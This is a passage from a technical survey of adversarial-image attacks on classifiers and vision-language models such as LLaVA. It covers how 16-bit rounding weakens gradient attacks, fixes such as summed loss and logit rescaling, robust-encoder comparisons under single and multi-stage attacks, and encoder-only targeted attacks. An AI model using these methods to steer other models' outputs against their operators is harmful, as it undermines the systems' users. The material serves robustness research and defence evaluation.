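Losing a few of the smallest slopes does little harm. Even if all 338,688 values of an image had slopes just under that limit, moving each value by 4/255 would raise the loss by less than 0.0002. The attack is at risk only if the whole gradient is that small, or if numbers become zero partway through the backward pass. If every slope at one layer is zero, every slope between that layer and the pixels is zero too.

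Averaging the loss over a batch of images makes this more likely. In a batch of 128 images, averaging divides each image's gradient by 128, or 2<sup>7</sup>, which is the same as halving it seven times. Starting from 1, a number can be halved only 24 times before it reaches the smallest positive number in half precision, compared with 149 times in single precision.

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on four ImageNet classifiers. They attacked images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set of 10,000 images, in batches of 1 to 128, using a one-step attack and a 32-step PGD attack. They ran each attack with the average loss and with the summed loss, in both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and averaged the results over five repeats.

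The largest drop was on the InceptionV3 classifier. With the average loss in 32 bits, PGD fooled it on 94.54% of images attacked one at a time and 85.47% of images attacked in batches of 128. Summing the loss instead of averaging it kept large batches from weakening the attack. Attacks in 16 bits were weaker at every batch size, but in large batches the 16-bit attack with a summed loss often beat the 32-bit attack with an average loss.

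In exact arithmetic, summing and averaging would give the same result, because these attacks ignore the length of the gradient. The 85.47% comes from a budget on the Euclidean length of the change, and for that budget the attack divides the gradient by its own length. Computing that length requires squaring every entry of the gradient, and the square of a small number can underflow (become too small for the format) even when the number itself does not. This may be why the batch effect was weaker under the l-infinity budget, which tests of captioning models normally use.

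### Confident models

As in the earlier "blue" and "navy" example, the loss pushes the reference token's logit with a coefficient of *p* − 1. When the model is nearly certain of that token, this is the difference between two almost equal numbers, and rounding *p* can change it a great deal:

| Probability of the reference token | Exact 1 − *p* | 1 − *p* after rounding *p* to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
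| 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In the last row, the gradient isn't zero yet, but it can point the wrong way. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9999 and "navy" 0.0001. The exact gradient favours changes that raise the logit of "navy" relative to that of "blue". After rounding, it favours any change that raises the logit of "navy", even if the change raises the logit of "blue" by more.

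Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived an upper bound on the relative error. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, and without any rescaling of the logits, it is

$$\delta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\big|(1-p_1)\,\nabla_x (z_2 - z_1)\big|}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the correct class, and *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the two largest logits. The largest rounding error, ε<sub>max</sub>, is 2<sup>−10</sup> in 16 bits and 2<sup>−23</sup> in 32 bits, so the bound is 8,192 times as large in half precision. It also grows as the model becomes more confident, because 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> shrinks.

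Eventually the other probabilities reach zero as well. According to Yu and colleagues, a probability reaches zero when its logit is about 16.6 below the largest one in 16 bits, or 103.3 below it in 32 bits. If every wrong answer is beyond this limit, the whole gradient is zero.

This happened in 32 bits in the earlier example, where the logits were multiplied by 100, but it can also happen on ordinary models without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one scanned mark, the small network ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10<sup>−43</sup>, but it was computed as zero. The gap of 97.8 between the logits is just inside the 32-bit limit of 103.3, but that limit includes extra-small numbers that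 have fewer accurate digits and that some software replaces with zero. Without them, the limit is 87.3.

In a version of ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images tested. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the model's accuracy at 100% even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the input with any image. When Mahmood and colleagues used the difference between the two logits as the loss, accuracy at that budget fell to zero.

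The gradient is less likely to vanish completely for captions, because the loss sums over all tokens. The model may be almost certain how to finish the word "giraffe", but it is rarely certain which word a person would use first. A one-word answer to an easy question is closer to the ballot case. Attacking several references may help here, because the model can't be nearly certain of two different answers at once, but it won't help if all ten annotators wrote "yes".

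### Steps smaller than the pixel spacing

APGD halves its step size during a run, and if the image itself has 16-bit values, the steps can become too small to change it. An initial step of 4/255 is about 32 times the spacing between 0.5 and 1, the range that covers the brighter half of pixel values. In a plain PGD update, the halvings have these effects:

- After five halvings, the step is 0.00049, almost exactly one spacing.
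- After six, it is slightly more than half a spacing, and rounding turns it into a full one. The pixel value moves twice as far as it should.
- After seven, it is a quarter of a spacing, and the value rounds back to where it was.

APGD's momentum term shifts these points a little. Darker values have finer spacing and can keep moving for longer.

The damage is probably small. In a run of 100 iterations, the seventh halving cannot come before iteration 93, so at most the last seven iterations fail to change bright pixels. With a starting step of 2/255, this can happen one halving earlier, at iteration 87. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would lose these fine adjustments anyway, since such files usually store whole brightness steps, each about eight times the half-precision spacing.

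Rounding the loss may do more harm, because APGD uses the loss to decide when to halve the step size. Between 32 and 64, half-precision numbers are about 0.03 apart. If a caption's loss rises from 40.00 to 40.01, both values round to 40 and APGD counts the step as a failure. Enough of these false failures make it halve the step size too early.

"Half precision" doesn't specify which of these numbers are stored in 16 bits. In Schlarmann and colleagues' released code, precision is a command-line option, and the example command for the 10,000-iteration targeted attack sets it to 32 bits. A public demo that calls the same APGD code loads a smaller OpenFlamingo model in 16 bits. It converts the image to the model's format before the attack begins, so APGD starts from a rounded image.

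Whether rounding erases small steps depends on the format of the step size. PyTorch, the library behind this code, gives a 32-bit result when it adds a 16-bit array to a 32-bit one. If APGD keeps its running copy of the image in 32 bits, small steps can accumulate until they reach the next 16-bit value, even though the model receives a rounded version each time. If the running copy has 16 bits, rounding erases each of those steps.

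### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to sum the loss over the batch instead of averaging it. In a model that processes each image separately, one image's pixels don't affect another image's loss, so the sum gives each image the same gradient as attacking it alone. Averaging the loss over a caption's tokens also shrinks the gradient, and summing over the tokens avoids this.

Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large constant, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. Without it, a slope of 10<sup>−8</sup> would become zero. With it, the slope is about 10<sup>−5</sup>, which half precision can hold with an error of less than 1%. In training, the software must then divide the gradient by the constant, but an l-infinity attack can skip this step because the constant doesn't change any signs. The constant can't be too large, since numbers above 65,504 overflow to infinity and make the gradient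 useless. Software for 16-bit training usually lowers the constant when this happens and raises it again later.

Loss scaling doesn't help when a probability has already rounded to 1, because the coefficient is then zero and multiplying it by 1,024 still gives zero. The attacker can avoid this rounding by converting the logits to 32 bits before computing the softmax (which turns logits into probabilities) and the loss. In the last row of the table above, the coefficient would then be −0.0001 instead of 0, which is large enough to stay nonzero when converted back to 16 bits. The logits would still carry rounding errors from the earlier 16-bit layers.

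Yu and colleagues change the logits themselves. Before computing the cross-entropy, they divide all logits by the gap between the two largest and multiply them by a factor *t*\*, which they recalculate at every iteration:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{t^* z}{z_1 - z_2},\ y\right)$$

Until an untargeted attack succeeds, they choose *t*\* to maximize the useful part of the gradient. With two classes, *t*\* is about 1.28, which gives the wrong class a probability of 22% no matter how confident the model was.

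They compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy in 100-iteration PGD attacks on classifiers. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled loss, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same kind of budget, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points lower with the rescaled loss than with cross-entropy.

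Rounding may not explain all of that improvement. Rescaling the logits also changes how heavily the loss weights each wrong class, which would alter the attack even in exact arithmetic. The 16-bit limits come from theory, and Yu and colleagues report no half-precision attacks. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Shrinking the logits could spread much of the probability over words unrelated to the image.

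### What the single-precision run can repair

The last untargeted run of the multi-stage attack, which uses 32 bits, can correct some of these failures. A gradient that was zero only because of the limited range of 16 bits becomes usable, and the run can make finer changes to bright pixels. If APGD restarts with a large step, it can also search further in cases where the half-precision run halved its step too early.

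But the run attacks only the reference that did the most damage in half precision. If rounding ruined the attack on the second caption, which would otherwise have done the most damage, the run continues with another caption and never returns to the second. A model confident enough to give a zero gradient in 32 bits, like the ballot classifier, also remains a problem. For questions, the targeted runs towards "Maybe" can help in that case, because the loss on a very improbable answer has a large gradient.

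A model run in "single precision" may still do some of its arithmetic less precisely. Mahmood and colleagues point out that on recent Nvidia chips, PyTorch by default computes convolutions in a format called TensorFloat-32. This format has the range of single precision but only ten fraction bits, the same as half precision. Researchers can turn it off, but convolutions then run more slowly.

Rounding can also lower the robust score. If the 16-bit model generates the caption used to decide whether to drop an image, the score measures that version of the model. The 32-bit version might generate a better caption for the same altered image, especially where two words are almost equally probable. Retesting the dropped images in 32 bits would show how often this happens, without running another attack.

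The size of all these effects in vision-language models is unknown. The studies by Redgrave and Crum, Yu and colleagues, and Mahmood and colleagues cover only classifiers, and the comparison of the 2023 and 2024 attacks by Schlarmann and colleagues doesn't isolate precision. A direct test would attack the same images and references twice, once in each precision, with the same number of iterations and a robust encoder such as FARE-4. It could also count the images that start with a zero gradient, as Mahmood and colleagues did for ballots, and measure how far the final run lowers the score of the images that reach it.

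## Robustness tables and the gap between single and multi-stage attacks, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, researchers who trained a new robust encoder usually tested it with the multi-stage attack and compared it with FARE. Their encoders beat FARE, some by a wide margin. But FARE's score varies so much between papers that their results can't be combined into one ranking.

### The new defences

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder from the start on attacked web photographs and their captions, whereas FARE and TeCoA briefly retrain a finished CLIP. At each step, the attack changed the images so that they matched the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them with the right ones. Training used about 5.8 billion samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE used, and image size grew in stages from 112 to 336 pixels.

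They then attacked images during LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to answer questions and follow requests about pictures. With the new encoder alone, LLaVA scored 100.1 on COCO at 4/255, compared with 52.8 for FARE-4. Instruction tuning on images attacked at 8/255 helped mainly at that larger budget. It raised VQAv2 accuracy from 59.6% to 61.0% at 4/255 and from 41.1% to 52.4% at 8/255, but lowered the clean COCO score from 120.1 to 108.6.

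The comparison with FARE doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The new encoder is about twice the size of FARE's and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, while the FARE and TeCoA encoders in the same table apparently take 224 by 224.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used two existing image encoders, with 632 million and one billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on attacked web images and then on attacked ImageNet pictures. They trained LLaVA's connecting network and language model to work with each. Under attack at 4/255, the larger encoder gave a COCO score of 76.59 and a VQAv2 accuracy of 49.28%, compared with 35.14 and 28.94% for FARE-4. It was worse at reading text in unaltered pictures, with a TextVQA accuracy of 24.34%, compared with 33.40% for FARE-4 and 44.08% for the original CLIP.

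The method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, is closer to FARE. It retrains CLIP's encoder and leaves the rest of LLaVA alone. The loss for an attacked image *z* is

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t^+)) + 0.2\big) + 0.5\,\big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

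where *t*<sup>+</sup> is the image's own caption and *t*<sup>−</sup> is the caption in the same batch that most resembles the attacked image, apart from its own. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the first term is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the image's own caption leads by 0.2. The second term is FARE's loss, so the first term is what the method adds.

This addition brought a small improvement. At 4/255, the new encoder scored 48.1 on COCO, compared with 45.2 for FARE, and its VQAv2 accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 33.0%. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 33% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so no single dataset is conclusive. But the new encoder scored higher than FARE on five of six datasets at this budget, which suggests the gain is real.

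AdPO, a 2025 training method, teaches the encoder to favour correct outputs on clean images and reject the outputs that attacked images produce. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran the multi-stage attack on it at 4/255 and 8/255, using COCO and VQAv2. AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, but they judged it similarly limited under the stronger attack.

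The groups all say they follow the 2024 procedure, but their set-ups differ:

| Test | Multi-stage attack as described | Budgets | Images per dataset | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | The 2024 procedure, without further detail | 4/255, 8/255 | 500 | 336 for the new encoder, apparently 224 for FARE |
| Malik, Shamshad and colleagues | 100 half-precision iterations with several references, then single precision on the survivors | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 500 | Not given with the set-up |
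| Malik, Naseer and Khan | The same two stages | 8/255 in the main table | 500 | 336 for CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 100 half-precision iterations, then 100 in single precision on the survivors | 2/255, 4/255 | 1,000 | Not given with the set-up |

Read literally, the last description allows at most 200 iterations per image, a third of the longest untargeted search in the 2024 attack. The results suggest that the newer attack was weaker. With the undefended CLIP encoder at 2/255, it left LLaVA with a COCO score of 7.9 and a VQAv2 accuracy of 7.7%, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced them to 4.0 and 2.9%.

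### Why FARE's score differs between papers

Four papers give a multi-stage result for LLaVA with a FARE encoder at 4/255:

| Test | Original CLIP, clean COCO | FARE, clean COCO | FARE, attacked COCO | Share of clean score kept | FARE, attacked VQAv2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 115.5 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 40% | 30.5 |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | 121.7 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 49% | 30.5 |
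| Malik, Shamshad and colleagues | 126.49 | 117.26 | 35.14 | 30% | 28.94 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 121.6 | 107.8 | 45.2 | 42% | 33.0 |

The highest clean score, 117.26, is paired with the lowest attacked score, 35.14, so dividing each attacked score by its clean score makes the disagreement larger.

The most likely reason for the high clean score is that Malik, Shamshad and colleagues retrained the language model, which Schlarmann and colleagues had left unchanged. Malik, Naseer and Khan reprint results from *Robust-LLaVA*, including a clean score of 117.94 for FARE, and explain that the language models behind these results were fully fine-tuned with the new encoder. For their own main table they used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and FARE's clean score was 108.69. A language model trained on FARE's output can make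 better use of it. Retraining doesn't explain why the attacked score was lower. The retrained model may rely more on fine details that an attack can change, but nobody has tested this.

Image size may also matter. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A 336 by 336 image gives the attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change by the same amount. The loss wouldn't necessarily rise 2.25 times as fast, because each pixel covers less of the picture, and changing it probably affects the loss less. Malik, Naseer and Khan retrained FARE at the larger size to make their comparison fair, and note that their figures may therefore differ from the original ones.

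Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained FARE on COCO photographs instead of the original's ImageNet images, so that every method in their table had learned from the same data. This seems to have helped on COCO and hurt elsewhere. The retrained model's score under attack is higher than the original's on COCO (45.2 against 40.9) and lower on Flickr30k (16.1 against 22.8), and the clean scores differ in the same directions.

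Each group also drew its own random sample of images, so Wang, Xie and colleagues warn that earlier results are not directly comparable with theirs. The size of this effect depends on how much CIDEr varies between images. If the standard deviation were 50 points, the averages of two separate samples of 500 images would typically differ by about three points. Sampling could then explain part of the gap between 40.9 and 35.14, but not the gap between 52.8 and 35.14.

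Randomness in the attack itself seems to matter less. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues report FARE's COCO score under the multi-stage attack in two places, apparently from separate runs. The scores are 35.14 and 35.43 at 4/255, and 18.03 and 19.13 at 8/255.

The VQAv2 results agree much better, ranging from 28.94% to 33.0%. Short answers leave little room for differences in phrasing, and VQA accuracy doesn't use word weights that change with the sample. Caption scores are more reliable when compared within one table than across tables. FARE beats TeCoA on COCO at 4/255 in all three papers that tested both, but its lead ranges from 5.6 to 12.3 points.

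Success rates for targeted attacks on FARE vary similarly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues got their chosen text in 1.7% of 60 attempts with 5,000 iterations. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues succeeded in 12% of 75 attempts with 10,000 iterations. After retraining FARE at 336 pixels, Malik, Naseer and Khan found that targeted attacks at this budget were largely successful.

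### The same models under both attacks

Malik, Naseer and Khan avoided most of these problems by running a single attack and the multi-stage attack on the same models. The single attack was one half-precision APGD run of 100 iterations against one caption or answer.

Their table includes the two encoders from *Robust-LLaVA*, under the names AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. AdvXLCLIP-L belongs to the same family but skips the final ImageNet stage, and it is the same size as CLIP's encoder. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, keeps its output close to the original CLIP's. The developers of ViT-B/16 trained it on attacked ImageNet pictures only, without any captions. Each cell gives the score at 8/255 under the single attack, then under the multi-stage attack:

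| Encoder | COCO, CIDEr | Flickr30k, CIDEr | OK-VQA, % | TextVQA, % | VQAv2, % | VizWiz, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.34 / 1.63 | 3.77 / 0.54 | 8.12 / 0 | 6.52 / 0 | 26.34 / 0 | 8.94 / 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.34 / 11.34 | 11.29 / 3.18 | 23.48 / 8.23 | 5.00 / 1.20 | 25.66 / 13.18 | 22.69 / 13.28 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 38.06 / 14.96 | 22.45 / 7.39 | 22.96 / 12.80 | 8.52 / 4.74 | 36.14 / 21.76 | 19.44 / 13.15 |
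| FARE-4 | 48.55 / 17.91 | 29.41 / 8.15 | 22.92 / 8.08 | 11.14 / 5.66 | 35.72 / 19.12 | 33.89 / 23.91 |
| AdvXL-H | 70.91 / 43.90 | 38.52 / 21.95 | 29.56 / 23.04 | 10.30 / 8.12 | 35.30 / 30.32 | 27.89 / 23.65 |
| AdvXL-G | 72.16 / 45.30 | 40.33 / 23.48 | 31.52 / 25.12 | 11.94 / 9.42 | 39.50 / 32.36 | 27.33 / 22.70 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 80.96 / 53.14 | 47.23 / 30.00 | 35.40 / 26.60 | 19.46 / 16.44 | 45.26 / 37.60 | 30.01 / 23.04 |

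For captions, both attacks rank the encoders in the same order on both datasets, but the size of the differences changes a great deal. On COCO, switching from the single attack to the stronger multi-stage one lowers the scores of ViT-B/16, Sim-CLIP and FARE by just over 60%, and those of the last three encoders by between 34% and 38%. AdvXLCLIP-L scores 1.7 times as high as FARE under the single attack and 3.0 times as high under the multi-stage one.

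For FARE, the choice of attack matters more than the budget. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers its COCO score under the single attack from 67.22 to 48.55. Switching to the multi-stage attack at 8/255 lowers the score by another 31 points. *Robust-LLaVA* reports a lower score for FARE under the multi-stage attack at 4/255 (35.14) than under the single attack at 8/255 (46.66).

In visual question answering, the encoders' ranking changes on all four datasets between the single and multi-stage attacks. On VQAv2, AdvXL-H trails Sim-CLIP by 0.8 points under the single attack but leads it by 8.6 under the multi-stage one. AdvXL-H also overtakes FARE on VQAv2 and TextVQA. On OK-VQA, Sim-CLIP goes from slightly behind ViT-B/16 to 4.6 points ahead. In each of these cases, the single attack made two encoders look about equally robust when one was much easier to break. The change on VizWiz,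 where AdvXL-H overtakes AdvXLCLIP-L by only 0.6 points, is too small to mean much.

FARE leads on VizWiz under both attacks, although it is well behind on the other questions. Because "unanswerable" can be a correct answer on VizWiz, a model that recognises less of a picture can sometimes score higher. This may also be why several robust encoders beat the original CLIP on clean VizWiz questions. For example, FARE scored 42.6% and CLIP 38.8% in the test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

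Comparisons with Sim-CLIP need some caution. Nearly all of the scores for Sim-CLIP and ViT-B/16 match the single-attack scores in *Robust-LLaVA* to two decimals, even though the two papers describe tuning the language model differently. These two rows may come from fully fine-tuned models, while the others come from models tuned with LoRA.

Like the 2024 comparison, the table can't show which part of the multi-stage attack makes it stronger, and the longer search may account for some of the gap.

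### Why undefended CLIP seemed to keep a quarter of its answers

Under the single attack, LLaVA with the original CLIP answered VQAv2 questions with 26.34% accuracy, slightly better than with the robust ViT-B/16. The multi-stage attack reduced that 26.34% to 0, so the earlier score must have come from the single attack's poor search for adversarial images rather than any resistance in the model.

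The single-attack results contain another sign of this. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the lowest achievable score can't go up. But on TextVQA, CLIP's accuracy under the single attack rose from 6.20% at 4/255 to 6.52% at 8/255. In *Robust-LLaVA*, CLIP's VQAv2 accuracy was 34.72% at 2/255, 34.80% at 4/255 and 33.82% at 8/255. Something other than the budget was limiting the attack, possibly the vanishing gradient described earlier.

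The targeted runs towards "Maybe" and "Word" in the 2024 procedure could avoid this problem. Malik, Naseer and Khan don't mention these runs in their description of the multi-stage attack, and their appendix on targeted attacks lists only three target captions. Since they say they follow the 2024 pipeline, the runs may have been part of the code they used.

*Robust-LLaVA* contains indirect evidence that they were. Besides its main results, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues report how well attacked images transfer between models, and for this they used untargeted images from the multi-stage attack. The table compares VQAv2 accuracy at 4/255 when each model receives the images made against it:

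| Encoder | Single attack | Untargeted images in the transfer test | Main multi-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.80 | 33.42 | 0.52 |
| FARE-4 | 42.50 | 28.94 | 28.94 |
| AdvXL-G | 52.12 | 49.28 | 49.28 |

For the two robust encoders, accuracy on the untargeted images is exactly the same as in the main result. For CLIP, it is 33.42%, and a further step must have lowered it to 0.52%. Targeted runs could explain this, because they succeed easily on an undefended model but rarely on a robust one at this budget. If they do, a multi-stage test without them would have ranked undefended CLIP above FARE on VQAv2.

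### Which kind of training makes an encoder robust

In the comparison by Malik, Naseer and Khan, ViT-B/16, which was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, scored below FARE on most datasets. The encoders trained on attacked web images with captions scored far above FARE. Averaged over COCO and Flickr30k, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 41.6 under the multi-stage attack and FARE scored 13.0. These two encoders have the same model size and input image size, so the comparison is fairer than the one in *Double Visual Defense*, but they still differ enormously in how much data they learned from.

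Skipping the final ImageNet stage also helped. AdvXLCLIP-H, which is AdvXL-H without that stage, scored 42.26% on clean TextVQA, compared with 20.96% for AdvXL-H, and almost matched the original CLIP. Under the multi-stage attack, it scored 17.76%, compared with 8.12% for AdvXL-H. ImageNet's labels name the objects in a picture, so the encoder doesn't have to read text to learn them, which may explain why training on them harms TextVQA so much.

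Training a complete LLaVA for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik, Naseer and Khan looked for a cheaper way to pick good ones. They trained a matrix *W* to map each robust encoder's output φ<sub>r</sub>(*x*) onto CLIP's output φ<sub>c</sub>(*x*), with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\ W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

and then used the mapped vectors to classify images under a 10-step PGD attack at 1/255. The encoders trained on web images kept much more accuracy than those trained only on ImageNet, matching the later results with LLaVA. The attack in this check is weak, so it is better for choosing candidates than for measuring how robust they are.

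### The gain from adversarial instruction tuning

Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, Malik, Naseer and Khan repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning on attacked images. At each training step, three PGD steps changed the image by up to 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely. Training then adjusted the connecting network and language model and left the encoder fixed. The table gives averages over the two caption datasets and the four question datasets:

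| Test | Captions, ordinary tuning | Captions, adversarial tuning | Questions, ordinary tuning, % | Questions, adversarial tuning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.1 | 92.1 | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| Single attack, 4/255 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Single attack, 8/255 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Multi-stage attack, 8/255 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 30.2 |

A developer who used only the single attack at 4/255 would see clean scores fall and no benefit. The multi-stage attack at the same budget shows gains of 4.0 points on COCO and 3.2 on VQAv2.

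At 8/255, the average gain on questions is 1.5 points under the single attack and 4.3 under the multi-stage one. With 2,000 questions in total, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.5 points but is unlikely to produce one of 4.3. Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that the gain grows with the strength of the attack. This holds for all four question datasets at 8/255, but not for COCO, where the gain is 3.2 points under the single attack and 3.0 under the multi-stage one.

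The method depends on a robust encoder. Applying it to LLaVA with the original CLIP lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the multi-stage attack still broke the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues had also tried this, and their model "completely crashed". Even with AdvXLCLIP-L, retraining the encoder during adversarial tuning lowered the average caption score under the multi-stage attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

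### Newer models and weaker tests

Researchers have tested several models newer than LLaVA-1.5 using other attacks and scores. *PDA* (2026), for example, tests InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B as well as LLaVA, with PGD as the standard white-box attack. It scores captions with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP's vectors to measure similarity, so its results can't be compared with the CIDEr scores above.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses an older model, ALBEF, to alter image-text pairs, then tests whether newer models can tell if each image matches its text. Across four attacks, the success rate was 51% to 71% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 90% to 94% on LLaVA-Mistral-7B. Qwen's lower rate may not be a sign of robustness, because the attacks never used its own gradients. Changes made for ALBEF may only transfer less well to Qwen than to LLaVA. The question also has just two possible answers,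 so a model guessing at random would be wrong about half the time.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. Under one attack, Qwen2.5-VL's BERTScore fell from 0.895 to 0.845 as the budget setting rose from 0.002 to 0.005. BERTScore compares texts using word vectors from a language model, and even unrelated English sentences often score above 0.8. A drop of 0.05 can therefore reflect a large change in the caption's meaning, even if the score is still 0.845.

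Single attacks are still informative when they succeed. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues gave LLaVA two encoders at once, the robust AdvXL-G and the original CLIP. The attacker could exploit the weaker encoder, and a single attack at 4/255 lowered the COCO score to 18.07, compared with 93.21 for AdvXL-G alone.

A fairly high score for Qwen2.5-VL under a single APGD run would be weak evidence of robustness, since LLaVA with undefended CLIP also kept 26% accuracy on VQAv2 under a single run. Qwen2.5-VL's weights are public, so researchers could run the full attack sequence on it, including the attacks that target specific answers, with the same images and references as for LLaVA.

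## Attacks that use only the image encoder, 2023 to 2026

An attack on the image encoder alone doesn't need a caption or answer to work against. It also avoids running the language model, which takes most of the computation in an attack through the whole model. The attack changes the image until the encoder's output is far from its output for the original image, or close to the embedding of some other image or text. The language model then generates its reply from the altered output.

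### What the attack optimises

With φ as the encoder and *D* as a measure of distance, the untargeted attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(\phi(x + \delta),\ \phi(x)\big)$$

Nothing here depends on a reference, a prompt or a language model. A targeted attack can bring the output close to that of another image x̂, or close to CLIP's vector ψ(*t*) for a text *t*:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(\phi(x + \delta),\ \phi(\hat{x})\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(\phi(x + \delta),\ \psi(t)\big)$$

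PGD can solve all three, but the untargeted attack can't start from the clean image. The distance there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient of a squared distance is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Adding a little random noise at the start fixes this. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) add noise with a scale of 10<sup>−6</sup> to pixel values between 0 and 1. In half precision, most of those pixels would round back to their original values.

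The attacker also has to choose which of the encoder's vectors to move. LLaVA reads the vectors of the image squares and ignores the class token, which stands for the image as a whole. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, tried both on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original CLIP, using cosine similarity and a budget of 4/255:

| Vectors attacked | COCO, CIDEr | VQAv2, % |
|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 25.5 | 50.0 |
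| Class token and squares | 10.5 | 42.0 |
| Squares only | 7.1 | 38.4 |

The distance measure mattered even more. The COCO score was 39.6 with Euclidean distance, compared with 7.1 with cosine similarity. They suggest that an attack can raise the Euclidean distance by making large changes in a few dimensions, and that the connecting network may hardly respond to those changes.

Mei and colleagues also prove that a change in the encoder's output must reach the language model. In the first LLaVA, a single matrix *W* connects the two, so a change Δ*Z* in the encoder's output changes the language model's input by Δ*H* = *W*Δ*Z*, and

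$$\|\Delta H\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest singular value of *W*, the smallest factor by which *W* can stretch a vector. Its measured value on LLaVA-1.5 is 0.597, so a change can't vanish in that layer. The proof covers only a single matrix, though, while LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network. It also doesn't show whether the language model's output changes.

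### Matching a target text or image, 2023

Zhao, Pang and colleagues described an early version of the targeted attack in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They assumed that the attacker can't see inside the model under attack, so they altered images using public encoders such as CLIP and then gave them to other models. For each ImageNet photograph, they picked a random COCO caption as the target. One attack moved the image's vector towards the caption's vector. The other used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from the caption and moved the image's vector towards the picture's vector.

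Both attacks used 100 PGD steps at 8/255 and took about 0.6 seconds per image with one of CLIP's smaller encoders. On that encoder, the average similarity to the target text was 0.14 for clean images and 0.31 for Stable Diffusion's pictures. Matching the picture raised the altered image's similarity to 0.30, and matching the text raised it to 0.57, well above the similarity of a real picture of the target.

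Matching the text nevertheless worked worse than matching the image on other models. With MiniGPT-4, the similarity between the model's reply and the target text was 0.417 for clean images, 0.443 after text matching and 0.522 after image matching. Zhao and colleagues think the text objective overfits to the encoder used for the attack. The effect of image matching also varied widely between models, raising the similarity from 0.450 to 0.755 on BLIP but only from 0.388 to 0.400 on LLaVA.

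### Time and memory

Mei and colleagues ran their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B using only the image encoder, then added the language model's internal vectors to the objective and kept the rest of the attack the same. On COCO, the encoder-only attack took 52 minutes and the version with both took 3 hours 11 minutes, about 3.7 times as long. The longer attack was no better on COCO (7.3 against 7.1 at 4/255) and slightly better on Flickr30k (5.4 against 6.3).

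They also compared it with attacks that use the text loss. The hours are for a whole dataset on one A6000 GPU, and those for the first two attacks are estimates from a smaller sample:

| Attack on undefended LLaVA | COCO, CIDEr | COCO, hours | TextVQA, % | TextVQA, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single APGD attack | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
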